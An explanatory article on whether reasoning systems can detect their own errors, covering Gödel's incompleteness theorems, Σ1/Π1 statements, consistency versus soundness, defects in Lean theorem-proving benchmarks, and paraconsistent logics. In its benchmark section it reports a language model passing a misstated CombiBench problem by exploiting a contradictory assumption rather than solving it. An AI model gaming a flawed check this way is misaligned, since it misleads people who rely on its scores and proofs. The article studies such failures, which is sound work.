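# Can a reasoning system detect all its own errors? Consistency, hidden contradictions and the limits of self-checking

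## Formal systems, proofs and kinds of error

A formal system consists of a language, axioms and rules of inference, specified precisely enough that a program can check whether a given text is a correct derivation. Logicians devised such systems around the end of the nineteenth century to make the notion of proof precise, and people now use programs based on them, called proof assistants, to write machine-checked proofs. Formal systems are well suited to studying whether a reasoning system can detect all its own errors, because the correctness of a derivation does not depend on anyone's attention or judgement.

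Checking a derivation in a formal system can expose every misapplied rule. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931), a consistent formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Checking derivations also does not settle whether the axioms are true, or whether the theorem proved is the one the author intended.

### A small system and a large one

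Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, a formal system T must have a mechanical test for whether a sentence is an axiom and another for whether a step applies a rule correctly. A derivation, or formal proof, is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The last sentence in the list is a theorem of T.

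A very small example comes from Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*. Its language has the symbol 0, a stroke ′ for "the next number" (so 0′′ is 2), addition, multiplication, equality, and the connectives "not" (¬), "and", "or" and "if–then" (→). It has no variables and no way to express "every" or "some". The axioms are the tautologies of propositional logic, the usual laws of equality, and all sentences of the following six forms, where t, t₁ and t₂ stand for any expressions that name numbers:

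- ¬ 0 = t′
- t₁′ = t₂′ → t₁ = t₂
- (t + 0) = t
- (t₁ + t₂′) = (t₁ + t₂)′
- (t × 0) = 0
- (t₁ × t₂′) = (t₁ + (t₁ × t₂))

The only rule is modus ponens, which lets us write down B once we have A and A → B. Here is a derivation of 1 + 1 = 2.

1. (0′ + 0′) = (0′ + 0)′ (fourth form)
2. (0′ + 0) = 0′ (third form)
3. (0′ + 0) = 0′ → (0′ + 0)′ = 0′′ (equality)
4. (0′ + 0)′ = 0′′ (from 2 and 3)
5. (0′ + 0′) = (0′ + 0)′ → ((0′ + 0)′ = 0′′ → (0′ + 0′) = 0′′) (equality)
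6. (0′ + 0)′ = 0′′ → (0′ + 0′) = 0′′ (from 1 and 5)
7. (0′ + 0′) = 0′′ (from 4 and 6)

T is consistent if no sentence and its negation are both derivable. T is sound if every derivable sentence is true in the intended interpretation, here the ordinary natural numbers. Soundness is the stronger property, since a sentence and its negation are never both true. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, gives two other definitions of consistency: some fixed absurdity (usually written ⊥), such as ¬ 0 = 0, is not derivable, or at least one sentence is not derivable. All three definitions agree in classical logic because it allows any sentence to be derived from a contradiction, a rule called explosion.

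Zach gives a short proof that the small system is sound. Every expression in it names a number that can be calculated, so truth tables give each sentence a truth value. All the axioms are true, and modus ponens preserves truth, because B is true whenever A and A → B are. Every line of every derivation is therefore true, so no derivation ends with ¬ 0 = 0, which is false. But this argument is about all derivations, and the small system cannot express "all", so the argument has to be made outside the system.

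Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers, adds variables, the quantifiers "for every" and "there is", and induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n′ has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Induction gives PA infinitely many axioms, one for each property the language can describe, but a program can still recognise them. Truth is no longer easy to test, because no calculation can go through every number.

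PA is also sufficiently expressive, meaning that it can be used to represent computations and to reason about its own derivations. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry puts the threshold for Gödel's first theorem much lower, at Robinson arithmetic, or Q, which has seven axioms and no induction. The standard proofs of the second theorem need somewhat more, roughly primitive recursive arithmetic. Theories about other subjects, such as set theory, also qualify if arithmetic can be translated into them. The theory of addition without multiplication is too weak, since Presburger showed in 1929 that it proves or refutes every sentence in its language and that a program can determine which.

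### Checking a derivation and finding one

To check the seven lines above, a program compares each line with the axiom forms. If none matches, it looks among the earlier lines for some A and A → B that yield the line. The length of the text sets an upper limit on this work in advance. Checking a proof in PA works the same way, with different axiom forms. In *Gödel's Proof*, Suber warns against the natural mistake of treating a test for being a proof as a test for being a theorem.

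In the small system the confusion would do no harm, because its true sentences all have derivations and its false ones have none, so calculating whether a sentence is true also settles whether it is derivable. For a consistent system that contains Q, however, no program can decide whether any given sentence is derivable, a result that goes back to Church and Rosser in 1936. A program can still search for a derivation by generating every finite text in order of length and checking each one. The search will find a derivation if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever, and we can never tell from the failures alone whether it is about to succeed.

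Better guessing finds more derivations in the same time, which matters a great deal in practice, but it doesn't remove the obstacle. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, consider a program that proposes candidate derivations by any computable method, checks them, and answers "no derivation exists" after some computable number of failures. Its positive answers are all correct, but its negative answers are wrong for infinitely many theorems. If they were wrong for only finitely many, adding a table of those exceptions would produce a program that correctly sorts theorems from non-theorems, and no such program can exist. The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the guesses, so it applies to a language model trained on every proof ever written as well as to blind enumeration.

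### Proofs as numbers

For T to contain sentences about its own derivations, those derivations must be coded as numbers, which arithmetic can describe. Sider's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives each symbol a number (0 gets 1, the stroke gets 2, the equals sign gets 5, and so on), raises successive primes to those powers and multiplies the results. The sentence 0 = 0 becomes 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430, and factorising 2430 gives the sentence back. Applying the same method to a list of sentence codes produces a single number for a whole derivation. The one-line derivation consisting of 0 = 0 becomes 2²⁴³⁰, which has 732 digits. Nobody has to write such numbers out. Because a program can translate in both directions, "this text is a derivation of that sentence" becomes a relation between two numbers that a program can check. Any system containing Q has a formula for this relation, and each instance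 of the formula is derivable if it holds and refutable if it does not. Let □P mean "there is a number that codes a derivation of P". Then Con(T), "no number codes a derivation of ⊥ in T", is the arithmetical sentence ¬□⊥.

### Claims that one example settles, and claims that none does

A Σ1 statement is a claim that some number passes a check that a program can run on any number and always finish. A Π1 statement is a claim that every number passes such a check. (The letters recall sums and products, since "some" works like an endless "or" and "every" like an endless "and".) The negation of a Σ1 statement is Π1, because "no number passes" means "every number fails", and a program can also check for failure.

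"This program halts" is a Σ1 statement. For any number n, we can check whether the program stops within n steps, and if the statement is true, one such check can confirm it. "This program never halts" is a Π1 statement, and running the program without seeing it stop doesn't prove it, however many steps we run.

Statements about T's consistency divide in the same way. "T is inconsistent" is Σ1 because it means that some number codes a derivation of ⊥. If it is true, a search will eventually find the derivation, and anyone can then check it line by line. "T is consistent" is Π1 because it means that no number codes such a derivation. A century without a contradiction is evidence of consistency, and perhaps good evidence, but it covers only finitely many cases.

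Π1 statements can still be proved. Consider a program that starts a counter at 0, adds 1 at every step, and stops if the counter ever becomes negative. It provably never halts, because adding 1 to a number that isn't negative never makes it negative. Kang and Kim describe the general pattern, which programmers call an invariant: a property that holds at the start, survives every step, and rules out the bad outcome. The consistency proof for the small system works the same way, with truth as the invariant. The axioms are true, modus ponens preserves truth, and ¬ 0 = 0 is false. So the difficulty with Con(T) is whether T has the means to prove it, and not merely that it concerns infinitely many cases.

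### Three kinds of error

An invalid step misapplies a rule, as in "Every multiple of 4 is even; 6 is even; therefore 6 is a multiple of 4." Both premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow from them. In the small system, the same error would be to infer A from A → B and B. A checker would reject that line because no rule produces it.

The argument "Every odd number above 1 is prime; 9 is an odd number above 1; therefore 9 is prime" is valid, but its first premise is false. If that premise is an axiom of a system, the system's proof checker will correctly accept the derivation, because it checks lines against the list of axioms without checking whether the axioms are true. Hidden contradictions are also errors in the axioms. The rules of logic preserve truth, so if ⊥ is derivable in a system T, the axioms of T cannot all be true under any interpretation, even though each line of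 the derivation obeys the rules.

The remaining kind of error is a correct proof, from true axioms, of the wrong statement. Suppose a programmer wants to show that a sorting program works, and proves that its output is always in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list also satisfies that theorem. Kang and Kim raise the same worry about the mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, many of which came with proofs for the proof assistant Lean. Lean's acceptance of a proof supports the claim that the statement in the file is a theorem, but people must read the statement and its definitions to judge whether it is the one number theorists have in mind.

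In everyday speech, "fallacy" covers almost any bad argument. In the strict sense it means an invalid step, which a formal system can always detect if the program checking the proof implements the rules correctly. Someone who asks whether a fallacy could go unnoticed in a fully formal proof is therefore usually worried about one of the other two kinds of error.

### Hilbert's programme

The wish for a guarantee that covers a whole system, rather than one proof at a time, goes back to David Hilbert. *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme* (Glasman, 2026) recounts that in his 1900 Paris address, Hilbert said the most important question about a set of axioms was whether finitely many logical steps from them could ever produce contradictory results. Russell's paradox, published soon afterwards, made the question urgent by showing that naive set theory was inconsistent. Zermelo's axioms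 of 1908 blocked the known paradoxes, but in 1918 Hilbert insisted that it was "not enough merely to avoid the existing contradictions" and that one had to show that the axioms made contradiction impossible.

As Zach summarizes it in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* (2005), Hilbert's 1921 proposal was to express classical mathematics in formal systems and then prove those systems consistent by "finitary" means, that is, by elementary reasoning about finite objects such as strings of symbols. Zach's 2026 paper shows how the consistency proof was meant to work. One would find a method for turning any derivation of ¬ 0 = 0 in the full system, which includes infinite notions, into a derivation of ¬ 0 = 0 in the small system, where none can exist. The plan ran into trouble because it also required a finitary proof that the method always works. By the late 1920s Hilbert believed that a consistency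 proof for arithmetic was nearly complete, but Gödel then showed that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. No weaker theory contained in PA can prove PA's consistency either, and most logicians take finitary reasoning to be weaker than PA. Mathematicians went on using set theory without the proof that Hilbert had thought it needed.

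## Why a consistent system can still be wrong

An axiom can be false without contradicting the other axioms, so the consistency proof Hilbert wanted would not have shown that the theorems of mathematics were true. Logicians distinguish several guarantees of different strengths, and a guarantee's strength determines which kinds of theorem we can trust.

### From consistency to soundness

Let T be a theory that contains Robinson arithmetic (Q). Here are four guarantees, starting with the weakest.

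- T is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation.
- T is Σ1-sound if every Σ1 statement it proves is true. When T proves that some number passes a mechanical check, some number really does pass.
- T is ω-consistent if there is no property F for which T proves "some number has F" and also proves "0 does not have F", "1 does not have F", "2 does not have F", and so on for every number.
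- T is sound if everything it proves is true.

Gödel assumed ω-consistency in his first incompleteness theorem, where ω (omega) stands for the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on. Rosser showed in 1936 that a modified argument requires only consistency.

Each guarantee implies the one before it. If T is sound and proves "some number has F", then some number n has F, so T does not prove the false sentence "n does not have F" and is therefore ω-consistent. If T proves a false Σ1 statement, "some number passes check C", then every number fails C, and T can prove each failure separately by working through the check, so T is not ω-consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, by explosion, including false Σ1 statements.

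None of these implications works in reverse, as the following examples show.

### A theory that proves its own inconsistency

Adding the axiom ¬Con(PA) to PA gives a new theory, U. The axiom states that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA. We assume that PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe.

If PA is consistent, so is U, which adds the axiom ¬Con(PA) to PA. If U led to a contradiction, PA could refute ¬Con(PA) and so prove Con(PA), which Gödel's second theorem rules out. But the added axiom is false, because no number codes a derivation of ⊥ in PA. Since the axiom is a Σ1 statement, U is consistent but not Σ1-sound.

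U also proves that U itself is inconsistent. U has all of PA's axioms, so every derivation in PA is also a derivation in U, and PA can prove this. U can therefore derive "some number codes a derivation of ⊥ in U" from "some number codes a derivation of ⊥ in PA", and the derived statement is ¬Con(U).

U proves that a derivation of a contradiction exists, but this doesn't make U inconsistent. For any number we name, U also proves that the number doesn't code such a derivation. U is therefore not ω-consistent. Deriving a contradiction from these theorems would require combining infinitely many of them, and a derivation is a finite list.

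All of U's axioms hold in some mathematical structure. It contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by extra "nonstandard" elements that obey the axioms of PA but cannot be reached from 0 by adding 1 finitely many times. One of these elements satisfies the formula for "codes a derivation of ⊥", although no actual list of sentences corresponds to it.

So a proof of ¬Con(T) in T establishes that T is unsound, but not that it is inconsistent. If T is consistent, the sentence it has proved is false, and if T is inconsistent, it proves every false sentence. To know that T is inconsistent, we need to find a contradiction in it, and a search for one in U would run forever.

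### The other two gaps

We need slightly stranger theories to separate the remaining guarantees. We assume here that PA is sound. Let V be PA plus the axiom "PA proves some false Σ1 statement". V is not ω-consistent, because it proves that some number codes a PA derivation of a false Σ1 statement, but also proves of each particular number that it does not. If the number doesn't code a PA derivation of a Σ1 statement, V proves that it doesn't. If it does, V can prove the statement by the same derivation, and so proves that the statement isn't false.

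V is nevertheless Σ1-sound. Suppose it proved a false Σ1 statement S. Then PA plus the true axiom ¬S would prove that V's extra axiom is false, and so that every Σ1 statement provable in PA is true. PA + ¬S could then prove its own consistency, because if it were inconsistent, PA would prove S, so S would be true, contradicting the axiom ¬S. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA + ¬S would be inconsistent, which is impossible because all its axioms are true.

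Even an ω-consistent theory can have a false axiom. Using Gödel's methods, we can construct a sentence θ that amounts to "PA + θ is not ω-consistent". If θ were true, PA + θ would have only true axioms, so it would be sound and hence ω-consistent, which would make θ false. This is a contradiction, so θ is false and PA + θ is ω-consistent.

### What consistency does guarantee

If T is consistent, contains Q and proves a Π1 statement, then that statement is true.

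To see why, suppose that T proves "every number passes check C" but that some number n fails. Checking n is a finite computation, and Q can prove the result of any such computation, so T proves "n fails check C". T also proves "n passes check C", which is an instance of "every number passes check C". T is therefore inconsistent, contrary to our assumption. The argument works even if we don't know which number n is.

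Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It is a Π1 statement, because a program can check any given even number by trying all the possibilities. A proof in PA would establish the conjecture, and so would a proof in U, even though U has a false axiom. This is a large part of what Hilbert would have gained from a consistency proof. Whatever mathematicians thought of infinite sets, they could have used them to prove Π1 statements without fear of error.

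The result also applies to computer security. Kang and Kim define an exploit as a program that makes a system do something it is meant never to do, and the claim that no exploit exists is Π1. If a consistent theory proves this claim, the claim is true of the system as the theory's definitions describe it. Kang and Kim also require that one fix the theory before choosing the statement, since otherwise anyone could "prove" a program safe by adding its safety as an axiom. As the argument above shows, adding a false Π1 statement to T makes T inconsistent, and the guarantee is lost, perhaps without anyone noticing.

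Nothing similar holds for Σ1 statements, as U shows. If a Π1 statement is false, a calculation in T can find a counterexample. But a Σ1 statement is false when every number fails a check, and T may prove each failure without being able to prove that they all fail.

Many statements that interest mathematicians and programmers have the more complicated form "for every x there is a y". One example is the twin prime conjecture, that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. If the conjecture is false, there is a last pair, but no finite calculation shows that a given pair is the last, so a consistent theory could prove the conjecture even if it were false. A consistent theory could likewise prove that a program stops on every input when it doesn't. Σ1-soundness guarantees that theorems of this form are true, because each case ("there is a pair above 1,000", for instance)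 is a Σ1 theorem and so must be true. ω-consistency extends the guarantee to theorems of the form "for every x there is a y such that every z passes a given check", but only soundness extends it to theorems of every form.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A sound system proves only true statements, but they may not be the statements its user meant to prove. A person, or increasingly a language model, has to translate the informal problem into a formal statement. Lean's kernel, the small part of the system that checks proofs, does not check this translation.

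An early version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean, misstated a problem about an infinite word in the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N. To express "minimal", the Lean version assumed that no number smaller than N is a period of the word. But 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so by Lean's definition 0 is a period of every word. No word satisfies the assumption. A language model derived a contradiction from it and then used explosion to obtain the conclusion, without doing any combinatorics. The kernel was right to accept the proof, because a theorem about all words that meet the assumption is true if there are no such words. Such theorems are called vacuous. This one can be corrected by assuming only that no number strictly between 0 and N is a period.

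Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe this case and many others from five Lean benchmarks used to measure AI theorem provers. Several of the defects come from Lean's convention that every operation returns a value. In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, and 2/0 is 0 for real numbers. One problem in FormalMath, the largest of the benchmarks, compares numbers of the form a² + 1 with numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. In ordinary arithmetic, every number of the first form is also of the second, since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1. The Lean version uses natural-number subtraction, so b = 1 gives 0 + 5 = 5 instead of 2. The number 2 is then of the first form but not the second, so the formal statement is false.

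Other translations are true but easier to prove than the original problems. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality and the cases where its two sides are equal, but several Lean versions leave out the second part. Outside the benchmarks, an AI system called Aristotle solved a formal version of number 124 in a well-known list of Erdős's problems. That version was weaker than the one Erdős intended, which nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

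Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote twelve programs to check for such defects on a large scale. Some search for counterexamples or contradictory assumptions. Others look for risky operations, such as division, and issue a warning if they cannot prove that the divisor is never zero. The researchers ran the programs on 13 released versions of the five benchmarks, 10,318 entries in all, and obtained 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 were certain, meaning that a program could verify the defect.

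These figures are not error rates, because many entries are versions of the same problem and a warning doesn't always mean that a statement is wrong. When the researchers examined 55 warnings from the benchmark ProverBench by hand, they judged 42 to be real issues. Of the 398 certain findings, 199 are axiom declarations in ProverBench. These are bad practice because a prover can cite an axiom instead of proving it, but they aren't necessarily mistranslations. Another 79 findings are counterexamples to the formal statement.

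Defective benchmark statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two small provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B, had solved none of the originals but solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Pass rates fell when the researchers used a version of the ProofNet benchmark in which people had strengthened statements that were too weak.

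Language models can help find mistranslations, but people then have to sort out many false alarms. The researchers gave several models 92 problems and asked about six kinds of error in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, using extended reasoning, found 87% of the labelled errors, but only 30% of its alarms were correct. GPT-5.2 found 91%, and 24% of its alarms were correct. Newer models may well do better. The checking programs, by contrast, can show that a statement is false or vacuous but cannot show whether a true and meaningful statement is the intended one.

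### False targets in a project on learning theory

Mistranslations also arise when experts supervise the work. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) describes a project to formalise statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well predictions from a sample carry over to new data. People planned the proofs and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the Lean code, about 30,000 lines over some 500 hours of supervised work. Three of the statements the model was trying to prove were false, and all three survived several rounds of its own review.

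One statement concerned covering numbers, which count how many balls of a given radius it takes to cover a set. It needed a limit on how fast this count grows when the radius is halved, but its assumptions guaranteed only that the count is finite. For example, a thousand points, each at distance 1 from all the others, fit inside one ball of radius 1 but need a thousand balls of radius ½. Another statement offered two alternatives, but neither held for some parameter values. The third used the area of a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve, but the curve could rise above the rectangle.

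In each case the model kept returning "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and suggested increasingly drastic changes to the structure of the argument. People eventually showed that the statements were false by constructing counterexamples. The model never proved any of the three, although Zhang and colleagues introduce them as examples of the most dangerous kind of failure, a successful proof of a false statement. If Lean's logic is sound and its kernel works, nobody can prove a false statement without adding a false assumption. The attempts wasted effort, but the repeated failures were a useful warning. Zhang and colleagues recommend that people review each statement before anyone tries to prove it, look for counterexamples to any inequality that isn't obvious, and treat a persistent "sorry" as a reason to re-examine the statement.

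When a statement is true but has the wrong meaning, no failed proof reveals the mistake. The learning-theory project had to guard against this too. Lean assigns 0 to the integral of a function that has no integral, so an upper bound on an average can hold even when the average doesn't exist. The researchers added explicit assumptions that the integrals exist, which textbooks usually leave out.

### Errors planted on purpose

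*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of this a careful checking procedure can catch, using computer games whose rules the player has to discover. Their system, based on a language model, plays a game, writes down the rules it has inferred, translates them into Lean, and proves theorems about the result, for example that nobody can win a level within a given number of moves.

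The researchers set the budgets of two levels at 18 and 35, one unit below the true minimums needed to win, which they knew from an exhaustive search. In all six runs the system produced a proof of impossibility that the kernel accepted, but in two runs it had the rules wrong. In one, it missed a way to collect fuel and proved that winning takes at least 20 units, when the real minimum was 19. In the other, it mistook a shot that hit an obstacle for one that was out of range, and proved a minimum of 47 when the real one was 36. Both theorems were true of the games the system had described in Lean, but those games differed from the ones it was playing. In a third run the minimum was right, but the proof relied on fuel that the real game doesn't provide, and the argument failed when the researchers checked it against the game's own program.

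In another experiment, Pan and colleagues planted errors in three of these game models and compared two checking procedures. One was a Python program that checks certificates, the numerical data that a proof of impossibility relies on. The other combined Lean with a separate audit of the theorem statements.

| Planted error | Caught by the Python checker | Caught by Lean plus audit |
|---|---|---|
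| Invalid certificate | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Mismatch between the Python and Lean models | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Reversed bound | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Vacuous theorem | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Wrong rule in the model | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Wrong goal or wrong version of the model | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The audit was essential for catching the vacuous theorems, because the kernel can accept them as they stand. It caught all six, but they all had impossible premises or no starting states, so we can't assume it would catch subtler ones. The zeros for wrong rules depend less on sample size, because neither procedure compares the rules with the real game, so neither can detect rules that are consistent but mistaken.

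To find a wrong rule in a consistent model of a game, someone has to test the model by playing the game. Pan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a model with one wrong rule, a valid proof based on that model, and access to the game, and asked it to find a move whose outcome the model predicted incorrectly. On the easier level, Claude succeeded in 16 of 42 attempts. It succeeded in 29 when the researchers also listed the rules that the proof used, almost as many as the 30 when they told it which rule was wrong. A formal proof is useful here because it shows exactly which assumptions need testing. On the harder level, though, Claude succeeded in only 1 of 21 attempts without the list, 3 with it, and 5 when it knew the faulty rule.

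## How one contradiction proves everything, and when it does not

A game model with one wrong rule yields some false theorems, but if the model is consistent, many false statements remain unprovable. If the rules contradict each other, every statement becomes a theorem, a result called explosion. Deriving any statement from a contradiction takes only four lines, though some logicians reject the last step.

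### The four lines

Suppose a hospital's database contains two conflicting entries about a patient, Mrs Lee. Let A be "Mrs Lee is allergic to penicillin" and let B be "the hospital has a million beds". The symbol ∨ means "or" and allows both statements to be true.

1. A (entry from the pharmacy)
2. ¬A (entry from her family doctor)
3. A ∨ B (from 1)
4. B (from 2 and 3)

Line 3 uses addition, the rule that if A is true, then "A or B" is true for any statement B. Line 4 uses disjunctive syllogism, which is reasoning by elimination. At least one of A and B is true, and ¬A rules out A, so B is true. Because B can be any statement, the same four lines also prove that the hospital has no beds.

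The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits this argument to the twelfth-century logician William of Soissons. It is now usually named after C. I. Lewis, who found it independently in the twentieth century. No ancient logician seems to have accepted explosion, and it became standard only when Frege, Russell and others gave logic its modern mathematical form.

Modern logicians can also justify explosion without the four lines. They call an argument valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. A and ¬A cannot both be true, so the argument from them to any B has no counterexample and is valid, just as a theorem with impossible assumptions is vacuously true. In the small system of arithmetic described earlier, A → (¬A → B) is a tautology and therefore an axiom, so two uses of modus ponens lead from A and ¬A to B.

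### Why the theorems give no warning

A program that checks the four lines will accept them, because each line follows a rule. Looking at the theorems may not reveal the inconsistency either. An inconsistent version of arithmetic proves that there are infinitely many primes, and Euclid's proof of this is still valid there. It also proves that there are exactly twelve primes, but someone who has seen only the true theorem has no reason to suspect this.

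In an inconsistent theory, we can't conclude that a statement is true just because it has a proof, since its negation has a proof too. But if all the axioms used in a particular proof are true, its conclusion is true, whatever is wrong with the rest of the theory. People who know which axioms are in doubt can therefore check whether a proof relies on them, but when the contradiction is hidden, they don't know which axioms to look for.

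A contradiction can also do harm without explosion. Suppose the database includes the rule "give penicillin to any patient who has this infection and is not allergic to penicillin". From that rule and the family doctor's entry, a program concludes that Mrs Lee, who has the infection, should receive penicillin. If she is allergic, the conclusion is dangerous. Yet it looks reasonable, and its derivation does not include the pharmacy's entry. This is probably a greater risk in practice than a proof about a million beds.

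### What people do with contradictory theories

People can use an inconsistent theory without deriving nonsense from it. Niels Bohr's model of the atom had electrons orbiting without losing energy, which contradicted the equations of electromagnetism that it also relied on, but physicists did not use the contradiction to prove whatever they liked. People usually have a particular question in mind and take only steps that seem relevant to it, so they are unlikely to use a contradiction about something else.

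People can also keep conflicting assumptions apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a formal version of this habit, called "chunk and permeate", and mentions the early calculus as a case for it. To find the slope of the curve x², Leibniz's method takes an infinitely small number d and calculates

((x + d)² − x²) / d = (2xd + d²) / d = 2x + d.

Dividing by d is valid only if d is not zero. The method then drops the final d, which treats it as zero, and gives the correct answer, 2x. These two assumptions contradict each other. Chunk and permeate puts "d is not zero" in one group of statements and "d is zero" in another, and allows only the formula for the slope to pass between them. Each group is consistent, and no step uses both assumptions.

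A program that searches for proofs has no such restraint unless someone builds it in. If it accepts any derivation of its goal and comes across a contradiction, it can use that contradiction to complete the proof. The language model that "solved" the CombiBench problem about infinite words did this. The danger from a contradiction therefore depends partly on how the reasoner chooses its steps, which the axioms and rules do not determine.

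### Logics without explosion

Relevance logicians object to explosion because they think an argument's conclusion should have something to do with its premises, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic* explains. A patient's allergies, for example, have nothing to do with the number of beds. A logic is called paraconsistent if explosion fails in it, for whatever reason. Paraconsistent logicians need not accept dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. Someone who rejects it can still want to reason sensibly from conflicting information.

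To avoid explosion, a logic must block one of the four lines. Most paraconsistent logicians who accept addition reject disjunctive syllogism. They must also restrict proof by contradiction, which offers another way to prove B. If we assume ¬B, the database still yields both A and ¬A, so we could conclude that ¬B is false. Relevance logicians reply that ¬B played no part in producing the contradiction, so the contradiction is no reason to reject ¬B.

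Graham Priest's logic LP, published in 1979, shows where the four lines go wrong if a statement can be both true and false. It has three values: true only (t), both true and false (b), and false only (f). Negation swaps t and f and leaves b unchanged. If we rank the values with t highest and f lowest, "A or B" takes the higher of the values of A and B, and "A and B" takes the lower. An inference is valid if its conclusion has the value t or b whenever all its premises do.

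Now let A have the value b and let B have the value f.

| Line | Statement | Value in LP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | b |
| 2 | ¬A | b |
| 3 | A ∨ B | b |
| 4 | B | f |

The first three lines are all at least true, so addition has preserved truth, but line 4 is false and not also true. A ∨ B is true here only because A is true. The truth of ¬A would normally rule out the truth of A, but not if A can be both true and false.

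A classical logician will answer that this assignment describes an impossible situation, and that failing there doesn't make an inference invalid. But we can also read the values as records of what someone has been told. Conflicting reports are possible, and often nobody knows which to discard.

### Belnap's computer

In 1977 Nuel Belnap proposed a four-valued logic for computers that answer questions using information from several sources. For each basic statement, the computer records whether any source has asserted it and whether any has denied it.

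| Reports received | Value |
|---|---|
| Asserted, not denied | true |
| Denied, not asserted | false |
| Asserted and denied | both |
| Neither asserted nor denied | neither |

The statement about Mrs Lee's allergy, A, has the value "both". Suppose that nobody has reported the number of beds, so B has the value "neither". A source has denied A, so the computer counts ¬A as asserted. A source has also asserted A, which is enough for the computer to count A ∨ B as asserted. But no source has asserted B, so the computer doesn't conclude that the hospital has a million beds.

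Programmers try to remove contradictions from a database, but typing errors and disagreements between sources keep producing new ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that no general method can find them all. A tolerant logic limits the damage from those that remain.

Belnap's four values suit a single computer whose sources only assert or deny each statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* considers several such computers that send their answers to a server. If one reports "true" and another reports "both" for the same statement, none of the four values records exactly what the server received. A server that tracks every possible combination of the four answers needs sixteen values.

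### What these logics lose

We use disjunctive syllogism constantly, for example when a mechanic rules out the battery and suspects the alternator, or when someone fills in a Sudoku. LP also loses modus ponens if "if A then B" means only "not A, or B". With the values in the table above, A and ¬A ∨ B are at least true, but B is false. Many paraconsistent logicians therefore add a different "if–then" for which modus ponens is valid. In Belnap's logic, even "A or not A" can fail, because it has the value "neither" when A does.

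Most paraconsistent logicians want to keep classical reasoning where the information is consistent. Newton da Costa and his successors in Brazil developed logics with a symbol that marks a statement as behaving consistently. If A has this mark, we can safely use A in disjunctive syllogism, and a contradiction about A again leads to explosion. It is hard to know when the mark is justified, since someone may mark a statement whose contradiction no one has found yet.

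Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens pioneered in Belgium, allow disjunctive syllogism until a problem appears. Suppose that we accept these statements:

- Today is a public holiday.
- Either today is not a public holiday or the Sunday timetable applies.
- Either the Sunday timetable does not apply or the last train leaves at ten.
- The last train does not leave at ten.
- Either the last train leaves at ten or there is a night bus.

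From the last two statements we infer that there is a night bus. But the first three imply that the last train does leave at ten. In an adaptive logic, we then withdraw the conclusion about the bus, because it relied on a statement that turned out to be in dispute. We keep the convenience of ordinary reasoning, but further reasoning can make us withdraw a conclusion that looked established, even without new information.

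None of these logics ensures that the answers are true. If the family doctor's entry were the only one about Mrs Lee's allergy, Belnap's computer would report that she has none, even if the doctor was wrong. The value "both" marks a direct conflict, but someone still has to ask the patient or test her to find out which entry is right.

### An arithmetic that cannot prove 0 = 1

Blocking explosion also changes what a consistency proof for arithmetic has to show. For PA, showing that 0 = 1 is underivable amounts to proving consistency, and PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. In a paraconsistent arithmetic these are separate tasks, and in the 1970s the logician Robert Meyer found that showing 0 = 1 is underivable is surprisingly easy.

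Meyer's system R♯ has the axioms of PA but uses the relevance logic R, in which "if A then B" requires a connection between A and B. *Meyer's Relevant Arithmetic* (Ferguson and Priest, 2021) discusses one of his favourite examples, "if 0 = 2, then 0 = 1". In classical logic this is true merely because 0 = 2 is false. But in arithmetic modulo 2, where we count 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, 0 and 2 are equal while 0 and 1 are still different. Meyer saw no reason why treating 0 and 2 as equal should force us to treat 0 and 1 as equal.

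The same two-number arithmetic shows that R♯ cannot prove 0 = 1. *Inconsistent Models for Relevant Arithmetics* (Meyer and Mortensen, 2021) sets out a version in which an equation has the value b if its two sides are equal modulo 2, and f if they are not. "Not", "and" and "or" work as in LP, but "if–then" has a stricter truth table that makes modus ponens valid.

We then check that every axiom of R♯ has the value t or b. The least obvious case is the axiom that 0 does not come after any number, since modulo 2 it comes after 1. The equation "the number after 1 is 0" has the value b, so its negation also has the value b, and so does the axiom. The rules of R♯ never lead from t or b to f. Induction is also easy to check, because if a property holds of 0, and holds of the next number whenever it holds of a number, then it holds of both numbers in the model. Every theorem of R♯ therefore has the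 value t or b, so 0 = 1, which has the value f, is not a theorem.

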